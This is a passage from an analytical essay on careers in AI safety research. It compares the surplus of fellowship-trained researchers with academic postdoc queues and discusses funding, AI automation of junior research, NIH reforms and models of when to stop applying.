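Clay argues that the training itself causes much of this mismatch. Most fellowships select for research ability, so they turn away people who would be average researchers but outstanding advocates. Newcomers see that fellowships are the established route and try to become researchers, whatever their strengths. A research fellowship then counts as evidence of commitment to the field, which gives former researchers an advantage when they apply for management jobs. Clay also found that the few non-research fellowships were harder to enter than the research ones, with acceptance rates of 2% or less.

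Someone with long experience hiring for technical teams disagreed about management. They would choose the researcher over someone with a business degree, because teaching a researcher to manage people is easier than teaching a manager enough about the research to set priorities. That is a good argument for research teams, but it matters much less for finance, events or communications. In the analysis of job postings, leadership roles most often called for management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research and technical skills were not very important.

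The shortage may also result from how employers define a qualified applicant. Kairos and Constellation consider applicants qualified only if they are generally competent, strongly committed to the cause and knowledgeable about the field. They accept that specialists in finance or law can come from outside, but think program managers need to know AI safety well enough to spot opportunities. When *Talent Constraints* claimed that almost nobody outside the community had experience of building a field, a reader pointed out that environmental, labor and health movements have employed people to do this for decades. If employers could teach such people about AI safety in a few months, the shortage would be partly due to employers' unwillingness to train them.

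Sorting applicants better could help too. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collects rejection letters from more than 20 organizations and finds that nearly all invite people to apply again, which is poor advice for someone applying to the wrong track. Only a few programs tell people whether they came close or would suit a different kind of work. ML4Good, for example, has seven versions of its letter.

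Even so, the unfilled jobs couldn't absorb most of the surplus researchers. Kairos and Constellation think a few hundred people do non-research work in the field. If there are 400, the same growth and turnover as before would produce 140 openings a year, fewer than the 300 people finishing non-research fellowships. Filling those jobs could help the field a great deal, since one good manager may make several researchers productive, but it would do little for a couple of thousand research fellows.

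### AI systems that do junior research

New organizations may create fewer junior jobs than they used to. Interviewees told MATS Research in late 2025 that AI tools had completely changed how some company teams worked. Senior engineers got more from the tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. Organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, meaning the judgment to choose promising questions and decide what to try next.

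AI systems have since become good at part of that as well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, divide research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and test the last two. In each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert received an AI research problem and decided which experiments to run. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming ability made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

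The multiplier is based on how much computing a model needs to match the best human attempt at a task. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best of 24 recruited experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

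The quality of the final results has improved more slowly. Compared with the experts' scores, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no recent acceleration. The tasks also had clear scores and quick feedback, which much safety research lacks. A team can't simply check a score to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions. Jaffe and Sherburn also did not test the choice of problem, where senior researchers may add the most.

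Still, the results weaken the advice that people should learn research taste because AI will take over the coding. A fellow who is good at designing experiments for a problem someone else chose now competes with an AI system that does this better than most experts and costs very little. A senior researcher may get more done in a spare hour by directing AI agents than by guiding a beginner.

AI could also make supervision less scarce. If a junior researcher can ask a model to check an analysis or suggest a better experiment, a supervisor who used to have time for two juniors might manage four. But hiring would also depend on whether juniors still add something the model doesn't, so organizations might hire fewer of them even though each one is easier to supervise. The interviews and TasteVal don't show which effect will be larger, but jobs that consist mostly of running other people's experiments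 will probably disappear first.

### New money

Anthropic's stock market listing could bring far more money into the field. In October 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the seven founders' shares at about $99 billion, of which they have pledged to give away 80%. At the price Anthropic sold shares for on November 18, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

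These sums are far larger than the cost of AI safety work. If each of the 1,100 people in the field costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the total is $330 million a year. One percent of the founders' pledge would pay for all of them for more than three years.

But the donors haven't set this money aside for AI safety, and most of it isn't available yet. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable" statements of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell or give away their shares. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company will more than match, and much of that could start to become available in spring 2027. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund but has announced no timetable for spending it.

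*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes global poverty and animal welfare charities preparing to seek money from the same donors. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said in July that the organization might grow a lot. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the field's largest existing funder and its likely new donors have ties to the same company.

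Funders may struggle to spend the money well because the field has few grantmakers. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team, but *Talent Constraints* suggests that growing much faster would probably lower the quality of their decisions. Kairos and Constellation expect new money to go unspent if there aren't enough people to run projects.

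What funders pay for will also affect the surplus. A fellowship can add 50 places within months if it finds the mentors, whereas a new research organization needs a leader, a plan and several years of funding. If donors want quick results, they may pay for training first. The number of job seekers could then grow faster than the number of jobs, much as extra NIH money brought in more postdocs. Funding experienced researchers to lead new teams would do more to relieve the shortage of supervision.

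The value of a donation in shares also depends on the share price. Canelakes reports that the estimated value of Anthropic's and its employees' commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell by $12 billion within days of the listing. A large fall in AI stocks could reduce donations just as AI companies stopped hiring.

### Tournament, queue or mismatch

Getting into a fellowship is mostly a tournament, because a mentor with two places picks the two applicants they rank highest. Programs that leave places empty are an exception, but popular mentors can't typically have empty places, because they have far more good applicants than places. Getting an advertised junior research job with dozens of qualified applicants is also mostly a tournament.

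However, the scarce resource in this competition is usually supervision rather than the post itself. More money for salaries would create more professorships almost directly, but it would create fewer junior safety jobs if nobody had time to supervise the people hired. The shortage of managers and operations staff is a mismatch of skills, and it worsens the supervision shortage when researchers have to spend their time running organizations.

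Employers in AI safety hire whoever needs the least guidance, so waiting for supervision does not by itself improve a candidate's chances. Candidates who have not learned to work independently are passed over for more experienced newcomers. Their chances improve only if they gain that independence elsewhere, or if enough of the people hired ahead of them become supervisors.

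## Reforms of the research workforce and what they achieved

American science committees have proposed ways to fix scientific careers since at least the 1990s, long enough to see which proposals anyone adopted. The economists who applied the tournament model to bioscience in 2001 ended with five, mostly for the NIH:

| Proposal in 2001 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put 50% to 60% of federally supported graduate students on fellowships or training grants, up from 26% | For postdocs, the trend went the other way: the number on NIH fellowships and training grants fell |
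| Give excellent students support to launch careers at the end of the PhD | The NIH had a small award for people who skip the postdoc, with 56 in 2023 |
| Help selected postdocs set up laboratories after two or three years | The NIH created the K99/R00 award in 2006 |
| Pay new postdocs 75% of a new assistant professor's salary, rising to 100% in the fifth year | Pay rose, but without this link, and the NIH's fifth-year stipend is only 9% above its first-year one |
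| Fund scientists who want to do research without heading a laboratory | The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, created the R50 award |

The NIH has created awards for a few researchers, as the economists wanted, but has done much less to change how laboratories employ everyone else. The reforms address different causes of the surplus, and some would mostly move the problem to another career stage.

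### Telling students the odds

If people enter science because they misjudge their chances, universities could help by publishing what happened to earlier graduates. *University Coalition Seeks to Improve Transparency on Career Prospects, Opportunities* (Weiler, 2017) reports that nine American research universities and a cancer institute agreed to do so in December 2017, as the Coalition for Next Generation Life Science. *Life science coalition releases first round of data* (Chua, 2018) reports that the first figures came out within months. This was real progress from 2001, when the leading biology departments that the economists contacted had no such figures.

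When a group of universities pooled data on their biomedical graduates, they found the figures hard to compare because each had interpreted the same terms differently. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* describes the classification they developed in response, which records the sector a graduate works in, the type of work and the specific job function. Coalition members commit to reporting at least the sector and type of work. "Further training" is a separate type, so a university shouldn't be able to count a postdoc as a research job.

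The best evidence on whether such figures change minds comes from the experiment with chemistry students. A link to placement rates made the students slightly less optimistic but had no detectable effect on their careers. Publishing outcomes helps people who want to plan, but it probably won't reduce the number of entrants much.

### Making trainees less of a bargain

Laboratories might train fewer people if trainees cost more. In 2012, a group of NIH advisers proposed a starting postdoc stipend of $42,000, with raises of 4% in the second and third years and 6% in each of the next four. The advisers wanted the larger raises to give principal investigators a reason to move experienced postdocs into permanent jobs. The NIH adopted the starting figure in 2014 but kept the raises at 4%.

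A second group, whose report the NIH (2023) published, recommended paying postdocs at least $70,000 in 2024, with adjustments for inflation after that. The NIH raised the starting stipend from $56,484 to $61,008, and BioNTX's *NIH to increase pay levels for pre- and postdoctoral scholars* reports that it planned further raises over five years. Those raises have been small so far. The starting stipend rose to $62,652 in 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2025), and to $63,480 in 2026, according to the NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026). The 2026 figure is 9% below the minimum recommended for 2024, even before adjusting for inflation.

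The incentive to promote postdocs has weakened too. Under the 2012 proposal, a seventh-year postdoc would have earned 37% more than a new one. In 2026 the difference is 17%, and the first two annual raises are each less than 1%. The stipend scale covers only NIH fellowships and training grants, while most NIH-supported postdocs are paid from research grants. The advisers wanted the NIH to "strongly encourage" universities to pay those postdocs the same minimum.

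Higher pay without a bigger budget means fewer postdocs. At $70,000 instead of $56,484, the same salary budget would employ 19% fewer people. The NIH's advisers accepted this, arguing that the quality of postdoc positions matters more than their number. Each postdoc would also have a better chance of a faculty post, since fewer would compete for the same number of posts, although better pay might attract more applicants for each postdoc position. American universities still had a record number of postdocs in 2024, but the first large raise came that year, so the record is weak evidence about the effect of higher pay.

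Laboratories can also rely less on trainees by employing permanent staff scientists. The 2012 advisers asked grant reviewers to be more receptive to proposals that included staff scientists, and the NIH told reviewers to keep remarks about job titles and salaries out of their assessment of the research team. The National Cancer Institute went further by supporting such scientists directly through its R50 award. The 2023 report lists the award as a response to the earlier advice but gives no results for its recipients, and it recommends broader pilot programs. In the biological and biomedical sciences, the number of postdocs fell by 7.6% between 2020 and 2021 while the number of other non-faculty researchers with doctorates stayed flat, so laboratories don't seem to have been replacing postdocs with permanent staff.

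A full switch from postdocs to staff scientists would greatly reduce entry. The salaries of two staff scientists would pay for about four postdocs at the lower end of the pay range given earlier. Over 20 years, four postdoc positions would employ about 18 people if each person stayed 4.5 years, while two staff positions might employ the same two people. The laboratory would create two lasting jobs and draw 16 fewer people into the queue. But anyone who graduated just after it filled those jobs would face a long wait for an opening.

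### Limiting how long people can wait

The NIH's advisers also proposed that nobody spend more than five years as an NIH-funded postdoc. Time at different universities would count toward the same total, with extensions for events such as having a child. The advisers knew that some universities already gave postdocs a new title after five years without changing their work, pay or benefits, so they asked for a strict definition of a postdoc. A definition could stop that practice, but it wouldn't give those postdocs better jobs.

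The NIH asked for comments on the limit in 2024. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) opposed a fixed limit without well-defined exceptions. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, supported a short, defined period but worried about how it would affect foreign scientists and people starting families (Riaz 2024, *Washington Update*). The NIH doesn't seem to have adopted the limit, so there are no results to evaluate. It does restrict its own postdoctoral fellowships to three years, but fellows can then move to a principal investigator's grant.

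A limit on how long postdocs can stay could lower their odds of becoming professors. Suppose laboratories employ 450 postdocs who stay for 4.5 years on average, and 15 faculty posts open each year. Laboratories then hire 100 new postdocs a year, and 15% of them become professors. If a limit cuts the average stay to three years and laboratories still want 450 postdocs, they must hire 150 a year, and only 10% will become professors. More people will miss out on a faculty post, though each will have lost less time. The odds would stay at 15% only if laboratories kept hiring 100 a year and shrank to 300 postdocs.

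Germany has had legal limits for much longer. Since 2007, the WissZeitVG law has generally let universities employ researchers on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the PhD and six years after it. Exceptions include contracts funded by outside grants and extra time for parents. When the time runs out, a university may have no permanent post to offer. In 2021, researchers protested online under the slogan #IchBinHanna ("I am Hanna"), after a fictional young biologist in a government video that defended fixed-term contracts as a way to stop one generation from clogging all the posts. The protesters replied that the law pushed experienced people out without giving them anywhere to go. Their accounts can't show how many careers the law ended or how many people it spared an even longer wait.

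### Preparing people to leave

In 2013 and 2014, the NIH gave out Broadening Experiences in Scientific Training (BEST) awards to make it easier to leave academia. According to *The “new normal”*, the program had 17 sites, and the Atlanta site prepared students and postdocs specifically for careers outside the usual academic path.

*A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* found that doctoral students at ten American institutions who took part in career training didn't take longer to graduate or publish fewer papers. Principal investigators might object that such training takes people away from the laboratory, and this finding answers them, at least for students who chose to take part. The study doesn't establish that the training got anyone a better job.

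The NIH's advisers later proposed that all postdocs spend at least 10% of their time on professional development of their own choosing, which would add up to more than five months over 4.5 years. This would help postdocs who want to leave academia, but those who want to work in industry might do better to leave five months earlier.

### Independence for a selected few

The K99/R00 award shortens the wait for some scientists by giving them money to start a laboratory. It pays for up to two years as a postdoc, then provides $250,000 a year for three years if a university hires the scientist as a professor or in an equivalent post. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* (Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 234 new awards a year from 2008 to 2021.

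It is the best-studied of these reforms. Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, followed people who applied to that institute between 2007 and 2017. They used a later application for an independent NIH research grant as a sign that someone had left the postdoc stage, because postdocs usually can't apply:

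| Group | Later applied for an independent grant |
|---|---|
| Won the award | 89.8% |
| Missed it, but reviewers discussed and scored the proposal | 55.9% |
| Missed it, and reviewers didn't discuss the proposal | 47.7% |

The award didn't make scientists independent any sooner, although that was one of its main purposes. Winners and unsuccessful applicants with scored proposals both made their first application a median of eight years after the PhD. Some of the 34-point gap between these two groups must come from reviewers choosing stronger candidates, since the comparison covers everyone with a score rather than only people near the cutoff.

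Even if the award caused the whole gap, it might not have added any professors. Universities have good reason to hire someone who brings three years of research money and a contribution to overheads, but if they had planned to fill the post anyway, another candidate lost it. If the cancer institute's figures held for all 234 awards a year, about 80 winners a year would get posts they otherwise wouldn't have, and most of those posts could come at the expense of other candidates.

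The awards are also concentrated at rich universities. Woitowich and colleagues found that 45% went to postdocs at 24 of the best-funded institutions, and that Stanford alone had more than the bottom 134 institutions combined. An award meant to shorten the wait can therefore strengthen the advantage of people already in prestigious laboratories. The NIH's advisers wanted to restrict the award to the first two years of the postdoc and judge applicants more on ideas than on past output. This would give applicants less time to build an advantage, but reviewers would also have less evidence, so luck might matter more.

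The NIH has also considered limiting how many grants one scientist can hold. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, about 11% of NIH-supported researchers had at least three research project grants in 2025, and a limit could free enough money for 1,900 to 5,230 more grants, depending on where the NIH set it. More people could then run laboratories. But they would want students and postdocs of their own, and the next cohort might face the same odds of running a laboratory.

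### Training fewer people

Admitting fewer PhD students is the most direct way to reduce the surplus, but it is the reform universities have tried least. A 1998 National Research Council report recommended "restraint" in the growth of life science graduate programs, as *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* recounts. A later proposal would have limited the number of PhDs and foreign trainees, but the number of science doctorates kept growing.

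The fall in admissions since 2025 is a poor test of the idea, because the uncertain funding that caused it may also reduce faculty hiring. A fair test would need a whole field to cut admissions while its number of posts stayed the same, but no single department has much reason to cut admissions first.

### Reforms that wouldn't help much in AI safety

Higher pay for trainees would do little for AI safety. The full-time fellowships already pay about as much as a postdoc, and most mentors don't pay their fellows, so a higher stipend wouldn't give mentors a reason to take fewer of them.

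Limiting the number of fellowships one person can do would harm some people, because a second fellowship can be a sensible part of a career change. Refusing to renew independent researchers' grants after a fixed time would have the same flaw as the academic limits, since it would end people's income without creating a job. Funders could instead require a plan for moving into an organization and pay for the job search.

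An award like the K99/R00 would need a different design for AI safety. A lack of salary money doesn't usually stop AI safety organizations from hiring junior researchers, and a newcomer who arrived with two years' pay would still need someone to supervise them. A grant that also paid for a supervisor's time would be more useful, as would one that let an experienced researcher start a team.

Training for other careers would mainly help fellows who lack strong machine learning skills, such as those who have spent a year on alignment theory, and researchers better suited to policy or operations.

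### Outcomes, rejections and referrals

Like academia, AI safety lacks good data on career outcomes, and fellowships could copy the universities' solution almost unchanged. Each program would report what its alumni were doing one and three years later, using shared definitions that separate permanent jobs from grants and further fellowships. It would also report the share of alumni it had traced, so that readers could distinguish a program that found 80% of its traced alumni in safety work after tracing only half of them from one that found the same percentage after tracing nearly everyone.

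Programs could also give rejected applicants better information. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling applicants when they met the standard but were rejected for lack of room, and listing similar programs that will soon take applications. This might keep more of them trying, since applicants who narrowly missed out in the Dutch grant study often gave up. A fellowship could test this cheaply by choosing at random which near-miss applicants get the more detailed letter, then counting how many in each group apply again.

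Sending every rejected applicant an encouraging letter doesn't create more places, so it can prolong the attempts of people who have little chance. A useful rejection has to discourage some applicants, or at least direct them to a different kind of work.

*Talent Constraints* also proposes that applicants who narrowly miss a place at one program go straight to the interview stage at another, and that organizations share a database of promising candidates. This could save applicants time. If 3,000 people each spend four hours on each of five applications, they spend 60,000 hours in total, while a single shared application would take them 12,000.

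But if the programs also shared a single score, one unlucky judgment could shut a good applicant out of all of them. Suppose that applicant has a 25% chance at each of five programs. The chance of getting into at least one is 76% if the decisions are independent, but only 25% if all five rely on the same score. Real programs' decisions aren't fully independent, so the true loss would be smaller. Programs could avoid most of this loss by sharing application materials and recommendations but not rejections. They would also need applicants' consent, and enough trust in one another's judgment to act on a referral.

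### Mentor evaluations and work trials

Employers told MATS Research that hiring would be much less uncertain if each fellow's mentor provided a structured evaluation of qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers who don't know the mentor could learn from it too, which might reduce the advantage of fellows with well-known mentors.

An evaluation form alone may not be enough, since MATS mentors' ratings of four qualities mostly reflected one general impression. Mentors also have a reason to rate generously when employers will see the results. Asking mentors for specific examples would help, as would checking their past evaluations against how their fellows later performed. Better evaluations would also make fellowship selection matter more, because people without a fellowship would have no comparable evaluation to show employers.

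Some interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four to five times as many candidates as a normal fellowship but would produce less research. Suppose half the candidates would be good hires, and mentors judge them correctly 80% of the time after 12 weeks but only 70% after four. Four short trials would then identify 3.5 times as many good hires as one 12-week placement, but 30% of the endorsed candidates would be poor hires, up from 20%.

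That is probably a good trade-off if the aim is to find people whom earlier selection missed, but it is a bad one if candidates need time to learn, because supervisors would spend more time judging people and less time teaching them. Short trials would also increase the number of qualified candidates without increasing the number of jobs. Other employers wanted evaluations longer than three months. Holding short trials first and then offering the most promising people a long placement could satisfy both.

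### More supervisors and different entrants

A research manager helps researchers plan projects, meet deadlines and solve problems, but doesn't necessarily decide what they study. *Talent Constraints* argues that good research managers don't need to be great researchers, and that they are among the hardest people to find. If a senior researcher has ten hours a week for juniors and each junior needs five, the researcher can guide two. If a manager takes over two of each junior's five hours, the researcher can guide three. Unlike another fellowship for beginners, this addresses the supervision shortage directly, but only if organizations can find the managers.

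*Talent Constraints* concludes that new training programs would still be valuable if they brought in more senior people or filled specific gaps, such as security. The field has career services for experienced professionals, but nothing for them on the scale of university AI safety groups. Experienced people can also find the hiring process hard to justify. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

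One alternative is a program like the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment, and those who passed could spend two paid years in a federal agency to see whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer that could run such a program, but several organizations could agree to accept the same assessment for finance, operations or management jobs. They would have to teach successful candidates about AI safety, which may be easier than teaching a recent graduate to run an organization.

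For policy work, MATS Research recommends placing newcomers in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks instead of giving them separate research projects. People who want technical jobs at AI companies could practice on a large shared codebase, where they would have to work with other engineers. Both proposals would give people experience that employers say fellows lack, but they would take more organizing than an ordinary fellowship. The policy placements would also depend on hosts who have their own work to do.

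### The case against limiting entry

Even if most of these changes succeeded, AI safety might still have more junior researchers than jobs. Fellowships could respond by taking fewer people, as reformers have long asked biology departments to do. The main objection is that AI safety may soon need many more people. *Talent Constraints* argues that the field might have to grow very fast to solve the alignment problem in time. A surplus that looks wasteful now could be valuable if donors fund dozens of new teams next year.

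The objection is strong for people who get proper supervision. In the earlier example, 200 supervisors had room for 200 new juniors a year, and half of those juniors became supervisors two years later. Halving the intake for one year would leave the field with 50 fewer supervisors, so it would have room for 50 fewer new juniors in every later year until it made up the loss. A field that expects to grow shouldn't leave those places empty to improve the odds for current applicants.

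The case for training more people is weaker once there are enough to fill the places available for future supervisors. If 2,000 people finish fellowships but only 200 can get the guidance they need to become supervisors, training 1,000 would still fill every place. Employers would have fewer candidates and the field would have a smaller reserve, but its growth would depend on the same 200 places. *Talent Constraints* notes that growing means founding organizations or enlarging existing ones, and that both need leaders and operations staff, of whom the field may be producing too few.

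AI safety can also keep a reserve of trained people who work elsewhere until jobs open. Someone who does a three-month fellowship and then takes an ordinary engineering job can come back when a new team starts hiring, perhaps with better skills. Biology can't do this as easily, because training takes years and people who leave research may struggle to return. In AI safety, short, inexpensive programs for trying the work are therefore easier to defend than a fixed limit on entry, provided the people running them are honest about how many jobs there are and don't encourage participants to go unpaid while they wait for one.

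## When to give up on a research career

People who fail to get a research post have to decide, often once a year, whether to try again. The years they have already spent, which economists call a sunk cost, shouldn't count in the decision because they can't get those years back whether they stay or leave. A postdoc who thinks that leaving would waste six years of training is counting a sunk cost. The training matters only if it improves the postdoc's chances from now on, and past rejections matter as evidence of how good those chances are.

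### Learning by trying

In 1979 the economist Boyan Jovanovic proposed a theory of job changes in which nobody knows beforehand how productive a worker will be in a particular job. The worker and the employer find out gradually, and workers who turn out to be a poor match leave. Robert Miller developed the idea in 1984 to explain why young people often try risky occupations first. A job with an uncertain outcome can be worth trying even if it looks worse on average, because a worker can leave a bad match quickly and stay in a good one for decades.

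Suppose someone has a 30% chance of being well suited to research. If they are, a research career is worth $200,000 more to them than their present job, and if they aren't, it is worth $200,000 less. Committing to research for life would lose them $80,000 on average. But if a fellowship that costs them $20,000 would show whether research suited them, they could stay only if it did. The fellowship would then be worth 0.3 × $200,000 − $20,000, or $40,000, on average. This calculation includes the option value of being free to leave, which they get only if they would leave on learning that research didn't suit them.

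*An Estimate of a Sectoral Model of Labor Mobility* (1990) estimated that, for workers in general, being able to change jobs raises expected earnings by roughly 8.5% to 13%, and that poor matches cause most job changes. The option to change jobs would be more valuable if jobs were easier to try, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* calls for more low-commitment ways for applicants and organizations to test their fit.

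### Stopping after the second failure

Now suppose that half of the applicants for research posts are strong, with a 40% chance of getting a post each year, and half are weak, with a 5% chance. Applicants don't know which group they are in. If s is the probability that a person is strong, then

chance of a post next year = 0.4s + 0.05(1 − s)

A strong applicant fails in 60% of years and a weak one in 95%, so after a failure the probability of being strong falls to

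0.6s ÷ (0.6s + 0.95(1 − s))

If a post is worth six times what a year of trying costs, another year is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one in six.

| Failures so far | Probability of being strong | Chance of a post next year | Expected gain, in years' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 22.5% | +0.35 |
| 1 | 39% | 18.5% | +0.11 |
| 2 | 29% | 15.0% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 20% | 12.0% | −0.28 |

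The applicant should stop after two failed attempts. A third wouldn't be worth making, even for the information, because another failure would only lower the odds of success further.

At the start, a plan to stop after two failures is worth 0.44 of a year's costs. A plan to keep trying for up to five years is worth only 0.03, because the losses in the later years cancel nearly all the gains from the first two.

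The rule still turns away good people, since 36% of strong applicants fail twice. These applicants make up 29% of everyone who stops. Someone who stops at the right time may be capable of the work and might have got a post the following year.

### What would change the stopping point

Rejection is weaker evidence that an applicant is weak when selection is noisy, as it is in grant review. Suppose strong applicants have a 30% chance and weak ones 15%, which keeps the average at 22.5%. After two failures, the chance of a post is 21%, and it stays above the break-even until the eleventh failure. Noise is a reason to persist only if the average chance is high enough to begin with. If it were 10% for everyone, it wouldn't be worth trying even once.

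A year without any interviews lowers an applicant's estimated chance of success more than a year of near misses does. Suppose that, among applicants who fail in a given year, strong ones are three times as likely as weak ones to have reached a final interview. Someone who reached one in the second year but failed then has about a 24% chance of succeeding in the third, which is enough to justify another try.

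Applicants with better alternatives should stop sooner. Many scientists who leave universities find well-paid work, so each extra year of trying costs them a good salary. If a better alternative job raised the cost of a year by a quarter, the break-even chance would be 20.8%, and the applicant should stop after one failure. A better alternative also reduces the gain from winning a post. If that gain also fell from six times the original yearly cost to five, the break-even chance would be 25%, and the applicant shouldn't start.

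Growth has the opposite effect if jobs increase faster than applicants. If each group's chance rose by 20% every year, the applicant should make four attempts instead of two. But if openings in AI safety grew by 25% a year while applicants grew by 37%, the recent growth rate of applications to MATS, each group's chance would fall by about 9% a year. The second attempt would then have a 16.9% chance of success, barely above the break-even point.

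### Whether people quit too late

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) used coin tosses to study whether people are too slow to make major changes. Levitt set up a website that tossed a virtual coin for people struggling with a decision. Usually, heads told them to make a change and tails to carry on as before. The study had 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job, and Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

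On important decisions, people whose coin toss came up in favor of change were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change, and they were slightly happier after six months. If the toss affected happiness only through the decision, dividing the difference in happiness by 0.11 gives the effect of changing on people whose decision depended on the toss. That effect was a gain of about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The estimated gain after two months was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

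In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends that people who can't decide choose the change. The evidence for quitting a job is weaker than this advice implies. The estimated gain in happiness was 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 9.7. The coin toss raised the share of people who quit by only 7 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies the difference in happiness between the two coin-toss groups, and any error in that difference, by about 14. For going back to school, the estimated effect after six months was almost exactly zero, but also very imprecise.

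The participants were also unusual. Most had heard of the study through *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics brand, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many never answered the six-month survey, and those who did rated their own happiness. Six months is also a short time to judge a career change. Since Levitt recruited people who couldn't decide, the results don't apply to someone with a clear reason to stay.

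Even if the rule is right, the choice it favors depends on a person's current situation. A software engineer with a secure job who followed it would try AI safety, while a researcher who has lived on short grants for three years would leave the field.

### Applying to MATS again

In the summer 2026 round, 567 applicants to MATS had applied before and 1,633 had not. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the first-timers. About two-thirds of all ranked applicants received an offer. If that share was the same for both groups, about 10% of returning applicants and 4% of first-timers received offers.

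MATS attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages, but its table shows that the mentors' decisions mattered at least as much. Returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely to reach the mentors for experimental research (49% against 31%). Once there, they were 1.8 times as likely to be on a mentor's list (26% against 15%), even though their average composite scores were almost the same as the first-timers'. Mentors seem to have valued something the composite score didn't measure. Returning applicants might have had better research ideas or chosen more suitable mentors, and some mentors may already have known them.

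This doesn't mean that applying again improves anyone's chances, because people decide for themselves whether to reapply. In the stopping example, 39% of those who fail once are strong. If all of them reapply but only half of the weak applicants do, 56% of the returning applicants will be strong. Their average chance will be 24.5%, compared with 22.5% for first-timers, even though nobody has improved. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it can't tell whether those who returned had narrowly missed a place or had failed at the first screen.

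Judging by the figures, a previous rejection doesn't rule applicants out, and those who have done more research since then have good reason to reapply.

### What an application costs

The blogger yeedrag recorded the time spent on applications to seven AI safety research programs:

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Work test, but no offer |
| Astra | 17.5 | Accepted an offer |
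| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| LASR | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |

In total, yeedrag spent 63 hours on applications and received three offers, an unusually good result. SPAR had mistakenly rejected yeedrag from every project at first, and corrected this only after two mentors asked what had happened. Later applications can take less time, because programs ask similar questions and Astra accepts the coding test and references that applicants used for MATS. Most people also spend less time on each application because they don't reach the last rounds.

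Pivotal shortened its application form after a calculation showed how much applicants' time mattered. The main form should take most people under an hour, and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes. At a 3% acceptance rate, if the average applicant spent two and a half hours, applicants would together spend about 80 hours for each place, which is little time for a nine-week fellowship.

### Three long searches

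*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes a successful job search. Jim, an urban planning consultant, was 57 when he decided to work on reducing existential risk. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and some contract work, and had talked one-to-one with nearly 140 people. He applied for 27 more jobs in early 2025. In June, after 50 rejections, he became MATS's operations director.

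Jim could afford to search for so long because he had savings, family support and part-time work. He also noticed that MATS hired him for skills he'd had before the search. The search had given him knowledge of the field and three references from people in it.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a former software developer who took a master's degree in Canada to move into AI policy and completed a government internship. They then applied for every government job that seemed related to technology policy, and to organizations connected with the International AI Safety Report. They stopped after a year without a single interview. People in the field had kept telling them they sounded extremely well qualified, but encouragement is easy to give, so it was much weaker evidence than the lack of interviews. The developer doesn't expect to regret the attempt, partly because it was a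 relief to feel good at something again.

A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* wishes they had given up on AI safety sooner, and is now happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job. They would have liked clearer warnings about the standard required, but aren't sure they would have believed them.

If Jim had stopped after 49 rejections, his story would have looked much like the developer's, except that he had been getting interviews, with eight at five organizations in the first four months of 2025. Under the stopping example, this difference would be a good reason for Jim to continue and for the developer to stop.

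### Keep applying, or set a limit

Pivotal advises anyone whose background is a plausible fit to apply, despite the low acceptance rate. Fellowships have an interest in giving this advice because they benefit from more applicants, but it is probably right when an application takes an afternoon.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* is more cautious. It considers someone who leaves a job to apply for AI safety posts, at a cost of c a year. They make n applications a year, each with a chance p of success, and the new job would be worth u more per year than the old one. If r is the rate at which they discount the future, the job is worth u/r in total, and trying breaks even when

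p = r·c ÷ (n·u)

Suppose that c and u are both $50,000, that r is one-third, and that the person makes 24 applications a year. The break-even chance of getting a job is then 1.4% per application, or about 15% over six months, so an attempt can be reasonable even if it will probably fail.

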